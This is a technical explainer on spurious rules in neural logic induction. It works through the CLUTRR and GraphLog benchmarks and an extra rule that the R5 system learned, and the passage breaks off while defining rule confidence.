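# Spurious rules in neural logic induction: learned rules that fit the training data but are absent from the ground truth

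## Relational prediction, logical rules and the systems that learn them

Relational prediction is the task of inferring how two things are related from relations already known. Given that Frank is Brett's son and Boyd is Frank's brother, a program should infer that Boyd is also Brett's son. Some programs compute this inside a neural network and output only the answer. Others learn explicit rules, such as "a son's brother is a son", and apply them one after another until a single relation remains. Neural logic induction means learning such rules with neural-network methods, usually by adjusting numerical weights until the rules reproduce the answers to a set of solved examples.

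In their survey *Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, DeLong, Fernández Mir and Fleuriot (2023) call interpretability the major benefit of rule-based methods, because a user can trace a prediction back to the rules behind it. This is less useful if the learned rules are wrong, and nobody can check them without knowing the right ones. Researchers therefore generate benchmarks from rules they wrote beforehand, called the ground truth. Learners tested on these benchmarks sometimes return the ground-truth rules along with an extra rule that fits the training examples but is not in the ground truth.

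### Graphs, paths and chain rules

A relation graph consists of entities (people, companies, proteins) and labelled arrows between them. An arrow labelled *son* from Brett to Frank means that Frank is Brett's son. Large relation graphs of facts about the world are called knowledge graphs. They are always incomplete, so people want programs that fill in the missing facts.

Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Logical Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, write a query as $(G, u, v)$, where $G$ is a graph and $u$ and $v$ are two of its entities. The answer is the relation that holds from $u$ to $v$. Each of their queries comes with a new graph, so a learner gains nothing by memorising individual entities and has to learn about the relations themselves.

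A relation path is the sequence of relations met when walking along the arrows from one queried entity to the other. A two-step chain rule shortens such a path by one step:

$$r_k(X,Y) \leftarrow r_i(X,Z),\ r_j(Z,Y)$$

This means whenever relation $r_i$ leads from $X$ to some $Z$, and $r_j$ leads from that $Z$ to $Y$, relation $r_k$ holds from $X$ to $Y$. The part to the left of the arrow is the head and the part to the right is the body. Since $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ always appear in the same places, we can omit them and write $r_k \leftarrow r_i, r_j$.

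Take a short story from Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), in *CLUTRR*, a benchmark about families. Frank goes to the park with his father, Brett. Frank phones his brother, Boyd. Boyd goes to a baseball game with his son, Jim. How is Jim related to Brett? The path from Brett to Jim is *son, brother, son*, and two rules are enough to reduce it:

- son ← son, brother
- grandson ← son, son

The first rule replaces *son, brother* with *son*, which leaves *son, son*. The second rule turns that into *grandson*. This is a derivation, a sequence of rule applications that reduces a path to a single relation.

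The order of the steps matters. Suppose a program starts from the other end and merges *brother, son* into *nephew*, which is correct, since Jim is Frank's nephew. The path is now *son, nephew*, and neither of the two rules above applies to it. The program can't continue unless it also has a rule about a son's nephew.

### The inductive logic programming problem

Inductive logic programming, ILP for short, is the branch of machine learning that gave rule learning its exact form. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, state the problem with three sets of facts, $(\mathcal{B}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{N})$. The background $\mathcal{B}$ holds what the learner may take as given. The positive examples $\mathcal{P}$ are facts that the rules should derive, and the negative examples $\mathcal{N}$ are facts that they should not. A solution is a set of rules $R$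 such that

$$\mathcal{B}, R \models \gamma \ \text{ for all } \gamma \in \mathcal{P}, \qquad \mathcal{B}, R \not\models \gamma \ \text{ for all } \gamma \in \mathcal{N}$$

where $\models$ means "entails". One way to test entailment is forward chaining: apply every rule to the known facts, add the conclusions to the facts, and repeat until nothing new appears.

In the family story, the background is the three stated relations, and the one positive example is that Jim is Brett's grandson. Since a query in these benchmarks has one right answer, every other label for the pair (Jim is Brett's nephew, Jim is Brett's brother) can serve as a negative example. The two rules above solve the problem, but so does the single long rule "grandson ← son, brother, son", and so does the pair "nephew ← brother, son" and "grandson ← son, nephew". The definition does not favour any of these three solutions,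 because it does not refer to the rules that produced the examples.

Negative examples narrow the choice of rules. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) gives a toy example with four people, of whom only Alice is happy. The rule "whoever builds Lego for a living and enjoys Lego is happy" covers only Alice. Without the first condition, the rule would also cover Claire, who enjoys Lego but is unhappy, and without the second it would cover Bob, an unhappy Lego builder. If Bob and Claire were missing from the data, the shorter rules would fit just as well.

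A learner also needs some limit on which rules it may consider, since the unrestricted space of rule sets is infinite. One such limit is to require two relations in each rule body. Evans and Grefenstette point out that this doesn't reduce expressive power, provided that the learner may invent relations as placeholders for intermediate steps. In their example, the learner starts from zero and a "next number" relation, invents a "next but one" relation, and uses it to define the even numbers. *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025) uses the same example to illustrate predicate invention, the usual ILP term for inventing relations.

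The strict definition fails on noisy data, where one wrong label can exclude the intended rules. Recent work often replaces it with a score for ranking rule sets. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) defines the best rule set as the one that misclassifies the fewest training examples, and breaks ties by choosing the one with the fewest literals (roughly, the shortest). This settles some ties, but it favours the ground truth only if the ground truth is short.

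### How neural learners hold their rules

Traditional ILP systems search through rule sets one by one or hand the search to a logic solver. Neural learners make at least part of the choice of rules continuous, so that training can improve it gradually. These learners differ in where they represent the rules.

∂ILP, the system of Evans and Grefenstette, uses a template to generate every clause, or rule, of a permitted shape. Two clauses together define each relation to be learned, and the system stores a weight for every possible pair. A softmax converts these weights into probabilities. The system then runs forward chaining with all the pairs at once, mixes their conclusions in proportion to the probabilities, compares the mixture with the labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The pair that ends up with most of the weight is the learned definition.

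Neural LP, from Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017), in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*, uses attention over relations at each hop. Every relation becomes a matrix with a one wherever the relation holds between two entities, and multiplying two matrices amounts to following one relation and then the other. At each hop the system uses a weighted blend of all the matrices. In the simplest version the whole computation is

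$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{k} a_t^k\, M_{R_k}$$

where $a_t^k$ is the attention on relation $k$ at hop $t$. To recover a rule, one multiplies the attentions along its body. If training for *grandson* leaves 0.9 on *son* at the first hop and 0.8 on *son* at the second, then "grandson ← son, son" comes out with a confidence of 0.72. (The full system has further weights that allow rules of different lengths.) Confidence here is a learned number. In rule mining, which finds rules by counting over a graph, the same word means the share of cases satisfying the body in which the head also holds.

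*R5* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) stores rules in a table, with each rule's body as the key, its head as the value and a score beside it. A network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) chooses which neighbouring pair of relations in a path to merge next, and the table supplies the head that replaces them. If the table has no entry for the pair, the system fills in an invented relation and may later discover which real relation that placeholder stands for. The system raises the scores of the rules used in a derivation if it ends in the right answer, lowers them if it ends in a wrong known relation, and removes a rule from the table if its score falls far enough.

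A graph neural network does not represent rules explicitly. It assigns each entity a vector of numbers and, in every round of computation, updates that vector using messages from the entity's neighbours. These messages depend on the relations between the entities. After a few rounds, the network combines the vectors of the two queried entities and outputs a relation. Lu and colleagues object that any rules such a network has learned are only implicit. Anyone who wants to read them has to extract them with a separate procedure, then show that an extracted rule agrees with the network on every input.

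### CLUTRR and GraphLog

CLUTRR has 22 kinship relations and a published list of 16 rules. The rules are gender-neutral ("a child's child is a grandchild"), and the second person's gender then determines whether the relation is grandson or granddaughter. To make an example, the generator builds a random family graph and applies the rules until they add no new relations. It then picks a relation as the target and works backwards through the rules to find a chain of facts that implies it. Crowd workers wrote the text used to turn these facts into stories. Rule learners such as R5 use the underlying graphs instead of the stories.

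The benchmark is designed mainly to test systematic generalisation, which means answering correctly on new or longer combinations of rules that the learner has met separately. Sinha and colleagues train on chains of two and three facts, or of two, three and four, and test on chains of up to ten. A learner that has only memorised the training paths will do badly on the long ones. In Lu and colleagues' 2022 comparison, which trained on chains of two and three facts, the accuracy of a graph attention network (a graph neural network that weights the messages each node receives from its neighbours) fell from 91% on four-step chains to 45% on ten-step chains, while R5's fell from 98% to 97%. Results like these are the main evidence that explicit rules carry over to longer problems. However, they measure only whether the answers are correct, and a learner can reach correct answers with some rules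 that are not among the sixteen.

GraphLog, the benchmark in the 2020 paper by Sinha and colleagues, uses artificial worlds instead of families. It has 57 worlds built from 20 relations, with 20 known rules governing each world and paths of two to ten steps. The relations have no meaning outside the benchmark, so common sense helps neither a learner nor a reader of its rules. The rules for every world are published, so anyone can compare them with a learner's output line by line.

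### Extra, redundant and spurious rules

An extra rule is any learned rule that is not on the ground-truth list. Some extra rules are simply wrong. For example, "nephew ← son, brother" is not on CLUTRR's list and gives the wrong answer on the simplest training examples, so a competent learner should discard it. Extra rules that remain after training need more specific names.

A redundant rule is an extra rule that the ground-truth rules together imply. For example, "grandson ← son, brother, son" is not on the ground-truth list, but it follows from "son ← son, brother" and "grandson ← son, son", so adding it changes no answer. Lu and colleagues open their paper with a similar case: if a woman's daughter is the sister of someone's father, the woman is that person's grandmother, which follows from two shorter rules.

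A spurious rule is an extra rule that fits the training data and that the ground truth does not imply. One example is "grandson ← son, nephew", the rule that the program in the earlier example needed when it merged the wrong pair first. No rule on CLUTRR's list has *nephew* in its body, so the list derives nothing about Brett and Jim from only the facts that Frank is Brett's son and Jim is Frank's nephew. The rule still fits the data because the list produces a nephew only as the son of a brother or sister, so a son's nephew is always a grandson within a CLUTRR family.

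Lu and colleagues print a worked derivation in which R5 uses a learned rule that is missing from CLUTRR's list. The question is how Cristina is related to Jeff, and the path runs *sister, mother, husband, daughter, aunt*. Partway through, R5 applies the rule "a husband's sister is a sister", and it correctly answers *aunt*. The sixteen listed rules also give *aunt* if the relations are merged in a different order: a sister's mother is a mother, a husband's daughter is a daughter, a daughter's aunt is a sister, and a mother's sister is an aunt.

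In a real family, of course, a husband's sister is a sister-in-law. It is tempting to conclude that R5's rule is spurious because it is false, but one of the listed rules in the alternative derivation has the same defect. A daughter's aunt may well be her father's sister, and then she is no sister of the mother. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they oversimplified kinship to keep the benchmark tractable. Being absent from the list and being false in the world are separate properties, and CLUTRR's relations supply an example of every combination:

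| | True in real families | False in some real families |
|---|---|---|
| On CLUTRR's list | A son's son is a grandson | A child's grandmother is a mother |
| Not on the list | A brother's wife is a sister-in-law | A husband's sister is a sister |

The lower left cell is perhaps the most surprising. *Sister-in-law* is one of the benchmark's 22 relations, but no printed rule has it as a head. A learner that acquired this rule would be correct about families but would still score lower in any comparison with the list. The nephew rule falls between the two columns because it usually holds but fails when the nephew belongs to the son's wife's side of the family.

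In GraphLog, no outside fact determines how relations combine. A rule can therefore be on the ground-truth list, implied by it, or neither, and the only other thing to check is how well the rule fits the data.

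## A worked case: the extra rule that R5 learned in GraphLog

In an appendix of case studies, Lu and colleagues print two questions that R5 answered wrongly, and one of these involves an extra rule. In one of the GraphLog worlds, R5 learned

$$r_5 \leftarrow r_8,\ r_{18}$$

This rule is not on the ground-truth list for that world, and the list can't imply it because no listed rule has the relation r5 as its head. R5 still learned the rule from the training examples, and r5 is the official answer to at least one test question. We can't judge a GraphLog rule by common sense, so we have to look at how R5 builds rules and how GraphLog produces labels.

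### How R5 reduces a path

R5 first collects paths between the two queried entities, taking all of them if there are few and otherwise a random sample up to a fixed number. It then discards the entities and keeps only the sequences of relations, so it cannot distinguish two pairs of entities connected by the same sequences.

At each step, a neural network rates the neighbouring pairs that R5 could merge. It uses features such as how often a pair occurs in the paths, where it occurs most often, whether the rule table has an entry for it, and that entry's score. Monte Carlo tree search then tries possible continuations and returns improved probabilities for the next merge.

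A derivation ends when one relation is left. The reward $z$ is 1 if this is the right answer, −1 if it is some other known relation, and 0 if it is an invented relation. Training minimises

$$l = (z - \nu)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log \rho + a\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\nu$ is the network's forecast of the reward, $\rho$ its probabilities for the next merge, $\pi$ the probabilities after the search, and $\theta$ its weights. The first term improves the forecast, the second moves the network's choices towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small.

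To test how much the network contributes, Lu and colleagues removed it and let the tree search choose pairs on its own. In GraphLog's World 2, R5 still found every ground-truth rule, but its accuracy fell from 76% to 50%. They attribute the drop to merging relations in the wrong order.

### From placeholder to rule

Each body in the rule table has exactly one head. For a pair of relations that isn't in the table yet, R5 randomly picks an unused relation from its 50 invented ones as a placeholder head. This lets R5 learn to combine two relations before it has determined which relation they imply.

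R5 later replaces these placeholders in a step that Lu and colleagues call backtrack rewriting. Suppose R5 starts with an empty table and the path *son, brother, son*, whose label is *grandson*. It merges *son, brother* into a placeholder $u$, and then $u$, *son* into a placeholder $v$. Because the derivation ends in $v$, R5 equates $v$ with the label and replaces it with *grandson* throughout the table. Later it meets the short path *son, brother* with the label *son*. The table reduces this path to $u$, so R5 replaces $u$ with *son* in the bodies and heads of all rules. The table now contains exactly the two ground-truth rules for this story, "son ← son, brother" and "grandson ← son, son".

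If R5 instead starts at the other end of the long path, it merges *brother, son* into $u$, and then *son*, $u$ into $v$. Again $v$ becomes *grandson*. When the short path *brother, son* appears with the label *nephew*, $u$ becomes *nephew*, and the table contains "grandson ← son, nephew", the spurious rule from the earlier discussion of CLUTRR. The two cases differ only in the choice of the first merge.

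In GraphLog the extra rule could have arisen even more directly. Lu and colleagues don't print the training examples behind it, but a single example whose path is r8, r18 and whose label is r5 would be enough. R5 would find no entry for the pair, store a placeholder as the pair's head, and replace the placeholder with r5 at the end of the path. Every similar example after that would confirm the rule.

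When rewriting produces a body that is already in the table, and the existing entry has a known relation as its head, R5 keeps that entry and deletes the new one. A competing head for the same body can therefore enter only after the old rule has left the table.

Backtrack rewriting makes the table smaller by merging redundant relations and rules, which Lu and colleagues present as a form of Occam's razor that prevents overfitting. But the rewriting relies entirely on the label of the current example, so if that label doesn't follow from the ground truth, the rewritten rule won't either.

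### Scores, and what it takes to lose a rule

Each use of a rule changes its score. These are the values that Lu and colleagues used:

| What happens | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| R5 uses a stored rule that has only known relations | +0.6 |
| R5 uses a stored rule with a known head and an invented relation in its body | +0.3 |
| R5 uses a stored rule with an invented head | −0.05 |
| R5 creates a rule with two known relations in its body | −0.1 |
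| R5 creates a rule with an invented relation in its body | −0.3 |
| The derivation ends in the right answer | a further +0.1, +0.35 or +0.8, depending on the dataset |
| The derivation ends in a wrong known relation | −1 instead of the amounts above |

The printed update formula sets the score to these amounts instead of adding them to it. But the amounts presumably accumulate, because an illustration in the paper shows a rule with a score of 4.303, which no single update could produce.

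R5 deletes a rule when its score falls below −1.2. If the score is cumulative, and a rule with only known relations gains 0.95 from each correct derivation and loses 1 from each wrong one, the rule breaks even when about 51% of its derivations are correct. With the other two bonuses, the break-even point is 59% or 42%. These figures ignore the slow decay described below and derivations that end in an invented relation. The threshold therefore removes rules that are usually wrong, but it can keep a rule that is wrong in a large minority of cases.

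After each episode, R5 also decays the scores, multiplying negative ones by 1.003 and positive ones by 0.997. The score of an unused rule therefore decreases, as Lu and colleagues write, but a positive score only shrinks towards zero and never falls below it. A rule with a score of −0.1 that is never used again would disappear after roughly 830 episodes. An extra rule that earned a positive score by helping with a few training examples would remain in the table indefinitely, even if it were never used again.

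Two further settings favour rules from short examples. R5 starts its first pass through the training data with the shortest paths. It can also give a bonus to a rule that solves a two-step example, because Lu and colleagues assume that such examples directly reveal the ground-truth rules. If the path r8, r18 did occur in training with the label r5, these settings favoured the extra rule as much as a genuine one.

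### The path r8, r15, r8, r4

The test question that Lu and colleagues discuss has the path r8, r15, r8, r4 and the label r5. R5 reduced the path with three rules, all from the ground truth: r19 ← r15, r8, then r17 ← r19, r4, then r18 ← r8, r17. It answered r18, which the benchmark scored as wrong.

Lu and colleagues then show that another order leads to r5. This one begins with the last two relations of the path:

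| | Merging r15, r8 first | Merging r8, r4 first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | r8, r15, r8, r4 | r8, r15, r8, r4 |
| After one merge | r8, r19, r4 | r8, r15, r10 |
| After two merges | r8, r17 | r8, r18 |
| After three merges | r18 | r5, but only with the extra rule |

The right-hand column first uses the ground-truth rules r10 ← r8, r4 and r18 ← r15, r10. This leaves the relations r8 and r18, but no listed rule has the body r8, r18, so a program restricted to the list could not produce an answer. The extra rule supplies the missing step, and the result matches the label.

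R5 reached its wrong answer using only ground-truth rules. The extra rule was in the table, but R5 did not use it, so it neither caused the error nor corrected it. If R5 had merged the relations in the other order, the extra rule would have given it the official answer.

The ground-truth rules also don't meet the definition of a solution in inductive logic programming, which requires the rules to derive every positive example and no negative one. Here the positive example is r5, and every other label counts as negative. The ground truth derives r18 but not r5. Adding the extra rule makes r5 derivable, but the rules still don't meet the definition because r18 remains derivable.

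### Why the order matters

GraphLog's rules were supposed to prevent conflicts. For consistency, Sinha and colleagues do not allow two rules to have the same body. They also write that a path between two entities will always imply a specific relation between them.

The ban on shared bodies does guarantee that merging one pair of relations has at most one result. Write $r_i \circ r_j$ for that result. A path of three relations can be merged from the left or from the right, and the ban doesn't make the two agree. The middle part of the test path shows this, using nothing but ground-truth rules:

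$$(r_{15} \circ r_8) \circ r_4 = r_{19} \circ r_4 = r_{17}$$

$$r_{15} \circ (r_8 \circ r_4) = r_{15} \circ r_{10} = r_{18}$$

Unlike addition, the operation is not associative, so the result of reducing three relations can depend on whether the first two or the last two are combined first. The rule-generation algorithm in Sinha and colleagues' paper compares rule bodies and checks for cycles, but it does not compare the results of these two orders.

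This is logically consistent. Forward chaining would conclude that both r17 and r18 hold between the two entities, just as two people can be both colleagues and cousins. The conflict arises because GraphLog permits at most one relation between any two entities and accepts one answer per question.

Different merge orders can give different results, and some give none. Each world has 20 available relations, which form 400 ordered pairs, but only 20 rules. Most pairs therefore have no rule, and a program that merges the wrong relations early can easily end up with a pair it can't reduce. Longer paths also have many more possible merge orders: two for three relations, five for four, and 4,862 for ten.

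Lu and colleagues describe GraphLog as noisy. They define a bad case as a logically wrong example, such as "the mother of a sister is a father", and report that worlds with longer paths contain more of them. *Neural Compositional Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023), which introduces another rule learner, describes the benchmark in nearly the same words. Some of this apparent noise may be due to the order of merging. If a path can reduce to either of two relations, the one that isn't the label will look like an error, even though the ground truth supports both.

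### How GraphLog chooses its labels

Sinha and colleagues generate the data in three stages, starting with the rules. Their algorithm goes through all combinations of three relations and rejects any rule whose head also occurs in its body or whose body is already in use. For each rule it keeps, it tries to add the inverse rule, which describes the same connection in the opposite direction. With 20 relations, this yields 76 rules. Each world receives 20 consecutive rules from a shuffled list, starting one rule later than the previous world.

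The algorithm then builds a large graph for each world, called the world graph. It places an arrow between two new entities and gives it a relation that is the head of some rule. Then it picks a rule with that head, inserts a new entity, and adds two arrows for the rule's body, so that a two-step path connects the same entities as the original arrow. It can expand the new arrows in the same way, or return to an old one and expand it again. Each time it uses a rule, it multiplies that rule's chance of selection by 0.8 so that the other rules are used too.

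Finally, the algorithm extracts questions from the world graph. For every arrow, it lists the paths up to a maximum length between the arrow's two ends. One of these paths becomes the core of a question, and the arrow's relation becomes the label. It adds some neighbouring entities as distractors and removes any arrows that would create a shorter path. The training and test sets use different paths.

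The label is thus the relation already stored in the world graph. The printed procedure never applies the rules to the path to derive a label. If the algorithm expands an r17 arrow into the path r15, r8, r4, the label is r17, and if it expands an r18 arrow into the same path, the label is r18. A solver given only the path cannot tell which label is correct.

### Where the label r5 could come from

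This explains how a path's label can differ from the result of one valid derivation, but it does not explain the label r5, which no ground-truth derivation produces.

If the generator did only what the printed algorithms describe, r5 could not have been the label for a path of four relations. Every expansion puts a new entity between the two ends of an existing arrow. The only other paths between those ends come from expanding the arrow and then expanding the pieces. Undoing the expansions one by one reduces any such path to the relation on the original arrow, so at least one order of merging always gives the label. No rule has r5 as its head, so an r5 arrow can't be expanded. Its ends would therefore not be connected by any path of several relations, and r5 could never be the answer to a question about such a path.

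Something else must have contributed, and inverse arrows are a plausible candidate. Sinha and colleagues specify that half of the relations are symmetric (like *sibling*) and that the other half have an inverse (like *parent* and *child*). Their algorithm for the world graph doesn't add inverse arrows, but suppose that the program did. Suppose also that the world has a rule r18 ← r̂8, r5, where r̂8 is the inverse of r8. Lu and colleagues print no such rule, but they don't print the whole list either. With five entities A to E, the test question could then arise as follows:

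1. The world graph contains an arrow from B to E with the relation r18.
2. The supposed rule expands it through A, which adds r̂8 from B to A and r5 from A to E.
3. The program adds the inverse of the first new arrow, which is r8 from A to B.
4. The ground-truth rule r18 ← r15, r10 expands the original arrow again, this time through C.
5. The ground-truth rule r10 ← r8, r4 expands the arrow from C to E through D.

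The stored relation from A to E is r5, and the path from A through B, C and D to E is r8, r15, r8, r4. This is exactly the test question. The same graph also contains a shorter path from A through B to E, with the relations r8, r18. Its label is also r5, and R5 could have learned its extra rule from an example like this.

CLUTRR has a close parallel. Its list of rules includes both "aunt ← mother, sister" and "sister ← daughter, aunt". Reversing the mother step in the first rule, so that it goes from the mother to her daughter, gives the second. The second rule is often right, but it fails when the aunt is on the father's side. On the inverse-arrow account, r5 ← r8, r18 is the same kind of rule. CLUTRR lists its version, whereas GraphLog's generator would have produced the pattern in the data without listing the rule.

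The generator may instead have used rules from the full set of 76 when it built this world. The notation in the printed algorithms is loose enough to allow this. If r5 ← r8, r18 were among the other 56 rules, that would explain the label. However, the workshop version by Sinha and colleagues describes each world graph as generated from that world's own rules.

The other mistake in Lu and colleagues' appendix also counts against this idea. The path is r16, r20, r13 and the label is r13. R5 applied the ground-truth rules r6 ← r20, r13 and r3 ← r16, r6, and predicted r3. Lu and colleagues again found no way to derive the label from the ground truth, and this time R5 had no extra rule that would help. No other rule from the full set could help either. The last rule applied would need r13 as its head. If R5 merges the first two relations first, the body of the last rule contains r13, and GraphLog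 forbids a head that occurs in its own body. If R5 merges the last two first, the body of the last rule is r16, r6, which already belongs to the rule for r3.

Inverse arrows can produce this label without an unlisted rule. Suppose r16 is the inverse of r20, and the generator expands an r6 arrow twice with the rule r6 ← r20, r13, through a different entity each time. A path can then go from one of these two entities along r16 to the start of the r6 arrow, along r20 to the other entity, and along r13 to the end of the r6 arrow. The stored relation between the path's first and last entities is r13. A program that followed some arrows backwards when collecting paths could have a similar effect.

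All this is inference from the published descriptions, and neither team reports having traced these labels. The *GraphLog* code repository refers readers to a separate package, *GLC*, for the core of the generator. According to its README, GLC validates generated graphs with proof traces, which are records of the rule applications behind a relation. Such a check could catch labels that the rules don't support. But the README doesn't mention inverse arrows, and GLC's author describes the package as a later rewrite that incorporates lessons from CLUTRR and GraphLog, so it is weak evidence about how the 2020 data was generated.

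If the inverse-arrow account is right, the r5 label comes from a regular feature of how the graphs were built, not from random error, and R5 detected a real pattern that the published list omits.

### Would knowing the entities help?

Lu and colleagues interpret the case differently, treating r5 and r18 as two valid relations between the same pair of entities. They suggest that R5 can't choose between them without information about the entities, and offer the case as an example where "entity properties may help with logical inference".

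They are right that the path alone doesn't determine the answer. Calling both relations valid is more debatable. The derivation of r18 uses only ground-truth rules, while the derivation of r5 depends on the rule in question. The independent support for r5 is the test label and whatever training examples R5 learned the rule from.

The appeal to entity properties is hard to apply to GraphLog, because its entities have no features or attributes. Sinha and colleagues note this, and start their graph neural networks from random vectors. Any further information about an entity would have to come from its surroundings in the graph, such as the neighbouring arrows that the generator adds to each question. R5 ignores these unless they lie on a path between the two queried entities.

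Lu and colleagues combined R5 with R-GCN, a graph neural network that takes an entity's surroundings into account. This improved accuracy on all three datasets they tested, but the combined system uses R-GCN only when R5 fails to return a known relation. On the path r8, r15, r8, r4, R5 returned r18, which is a known relation, so the combined system would have given the same wrong answer. R5 also doesn't assign probabilities to its answers, so its output couldn't have shown that the relation r5 was a close alternative.

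## Why training data fit more rules than the true ones

R5 could learn the rule r5 ← r8, r18 because the training examples supported that rule. Many other rules would usually have fitted the same examples, since a finite set of examples is rarely consistent with only one set of rules. In the simplest case, we can count the alternatives.

### Counting the rule tables that fit

Suppose there are $K$ relations, every rule has two relations in its body, and each body has at most one head. A rule table then has one entry for every ordered pair of relations, and each entry is either one of the $K$ relations or blank. Now suppose that $M$ of these pairs never come up in training, either in the original paths or after a learner has merged some of the relations. No training answer depends on those $M$ entries, so we can fill them in however we like, and the table will fit the data exactly as well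 as before. The number of ways to do this is

$$(K+1)^M$$

With 20 relations, one unseen pair gives 21 tables that fit the training data equally well. Ten unseen pairs give $21^{10}$, or about 16.7 trillion, and at most one of these tables matches the ground truth everywhere.

The formula allows any relation to be the head of any body. GraphLog forbids a head that occurs in its own body, which leaves 19 options for a pair of different relations and about 6.1 trillion tables for ten such pairs. The formula also leaves out invented relations, which would add more options. It counts only tables that agree on every pair that came up in the data, although more than one entry may fit the data for some of those pairs too. However, a wrong entry changes no answers if answering future questions never requires it.

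A learner can always leave an unseen entry blank. This is usually right, because most pairs in a GraphLog world have no rule, and R5 does it for every pair that it never merges. However, a learner that leaves these entries blank misses any ground-truth rule whose body did not appear in its training data, while one that fills them by guessing ends up with extra rules.

*Identifiability of Relational Queries in Multi-View Pretraining* (2026) proves a general limit on such guesses. If two possible worlds produce the same evidence but have different answers to a yes-or-no question, a predictor that sees only this evidence must behave the same way in both. It is therefore wrong with probability at least 1/2 in at least one of them. More evidence of the same kind doesn't help, because it would also be the same in both worlds.

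With 21 possible entries for an unseen pair, the same reasoning gives a worse bound. A learner's probabilities for the 21 entries add up to one, so at least one entry gets no more than 1/21. If that entry is the true one, the learner is wrong at least 95% of the time. These are worst cases, and a learner that starts with good assumptions about which entries are likely can do much better on average.

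### Relations that always occur together

Seeing every relation in training is not enough if some of them never occur apart. Suppose a graph records where people live, where they work and which languages they speak, and everyone in the sample works in the country they live in. Two rules then make identical predictions:

- speaks ← lives in, has official language
- speaks ← works in, has official language

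Adding a million more people who live and work in the same country would not help separate the two rules, but adding one person who lives in France and works in Germany could. GraphLog avoids this particular ambiguity by allowing only one relation between any two entities, a restriction that real knowledge graphs don't have.

*HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a benchmark that tests rule learning with text games, specifies which examples a learner needs to see to recover a rule. In one type of rule, the outcome normally depends on a character's class, but one special attribute overrides the class. If only rangers appear with this attribute, a learner can't tell whether it overrides every class or affects only rangers. The examples therefore have to show the attribute with at least two classes.

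In another type of rule, the outcome is the sum of two numbers, one for each of a character's attributes. Suppose the numbers for *ranger* and one other attribute add up to 5, and those for *berserker* and a different attribute add up to 7. If no other examples link the two pairs, the sum for *ranger* and *berserker* could be anything, even though both attributes appeared in training.

### Long paths and wrong labels

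The label on a long training path gives the final relation but not the intermediate ones. Suppose the only example is the path *son, brother, son* with the label *grandson*. A learner can merge the first two relations into any relation $x$ and add the rule "grandson ← x, son". It can instead merge the last two into any relation $y$ and add "grandson ← son, y". CLUTRR has 22 relations, so 44 pairs of rules fit this example. A path of four relations has five merge orders and two free intermediate relations, so up to $5 \times 22^2 = 2{,}420$ sets of three rules can fit a single example.

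Short examples remove most of this freedom by fixing $x$ as *son* and $y$ as *nephew*, but they still allow the spurious nephew rule. Without short examples, the names of the intermediate relations could stay undetermined no matter how many long paths the dataset contained.

A wrong label can make a false rule the only one that fits. If 10% of labels are wrong and a body appears in one example, that example has a 10% chance of supporting a false head. If the body appears in three examples, the chance that at least two have wrong labels is just under 3%, and random wrong labels would usually differ. Systematic errors don't average out this way. If GraphLog's unexpected labels come from inverse arrows, for instance, more examples would strengthen the pattern.

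Learners that require a perfect fit perform especially badly on noisy data. Tiwari, Gray and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data*, using a network of 20 marriages between 15 Renaissance families in Florence. The Medici family starts with a mark, and each of 40 candidate rules can pass the mark from one family to another across a marriage. The learner has to predict which families end up with the mark without being told which rules are switched on.

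One learner kept a list of all possible outcomes and deleted each one that contradicted a label. When 5% of the labels were wrong, it deleted the true outcome in every run and eventually emptied its list. In the last quarter of the run, about 45% of its predictions were wrong. Another learner reduced an outcome's weight after each mismatch instead of deleting it, and only 0.2% of its late predictions were wrong.

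A learner that tolerates a few mismatches in a true rule must also tolerate them in false rules. This is how R5 can keep a rule that fails in a large minority of cases.

### How to read a missing fact

Rule learners face a further difficulty on real knowledge graphs, which contain few or no negative examples and lack many true facts. In Freebase, a large general-purpose knowledge graph, 71% of people have no recorded birthplace, as Khojasteh, Farjami and colleagues (2023) note in *Emulating the Human Mind*.

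A missing fact has two standard interpretations. Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues (2013), in *AMIE*, illustrate them with a person for whom the graph records no marriage. Under the closed-world assumption, every missing fact is false, so the person is unmarried. Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact is unknown, so the person may be married or single.

Both readings cause problems for a rule learner. The closed-world reading supplies many negative examples, but some of them are true facts missing from the graph, so a correct rule is penalized for predicting them. Under the open-world reading, a graph that stores only positive facts provides no negative examples. The absurd rule "any two people in the graph are married to each other" then derives every recorded marriage and contradicts nothing.

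One remedy is to use random facts as negative evidence, as an older ILP score described by Galárraga and colleagues does, but these can be too weak to expose a false rule. Suppose a learner has found the rule that a film editor's sibling is the film's producer. Only films whose editor has a sibling who did not produce them are counterexamples, and a randomly chosen person is rarely the editor's sibling.

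A rule can also fit the recorded facts because of which people the graph includes. Cornelio and Thost (2019), in *RuDaS*, give the example that anyone who is the CEO of a company is male. This rule might fit the facts in many knowledge graphs, but it doesn't hold for all the true facts outside them. They therefore built a generator that creates facts from known rules and then deletes some of them. Their example datasets are missing 20–40% of the rules' consequences and 15–30% of the facts the rules start from. Since the rules are known, one can check whether a learner has recovered them or only found rules that fit the remaining facts.

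### Confidence on a small graph

Rule miners usually accept that a rule will have exceptions and rank rules by confidence. Let $B(x,y)$ mean that the graph contains a path from $x$ to $y$ that satisfies the body of a rule, and let $r$ be the relation in its head. The support of the rule is the number of pairs for which both the body and the head are in the graph:

$$\text{supp} = \#\{(x,y) : B(x,y) \wedge r(x,y)\}$$

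Standard confidence divides this by the number of pairs that satisfy the body:

$$\text{conf} = \frac{\text{supp}}{\#\{(x,y) : B(x,y)\}}$$

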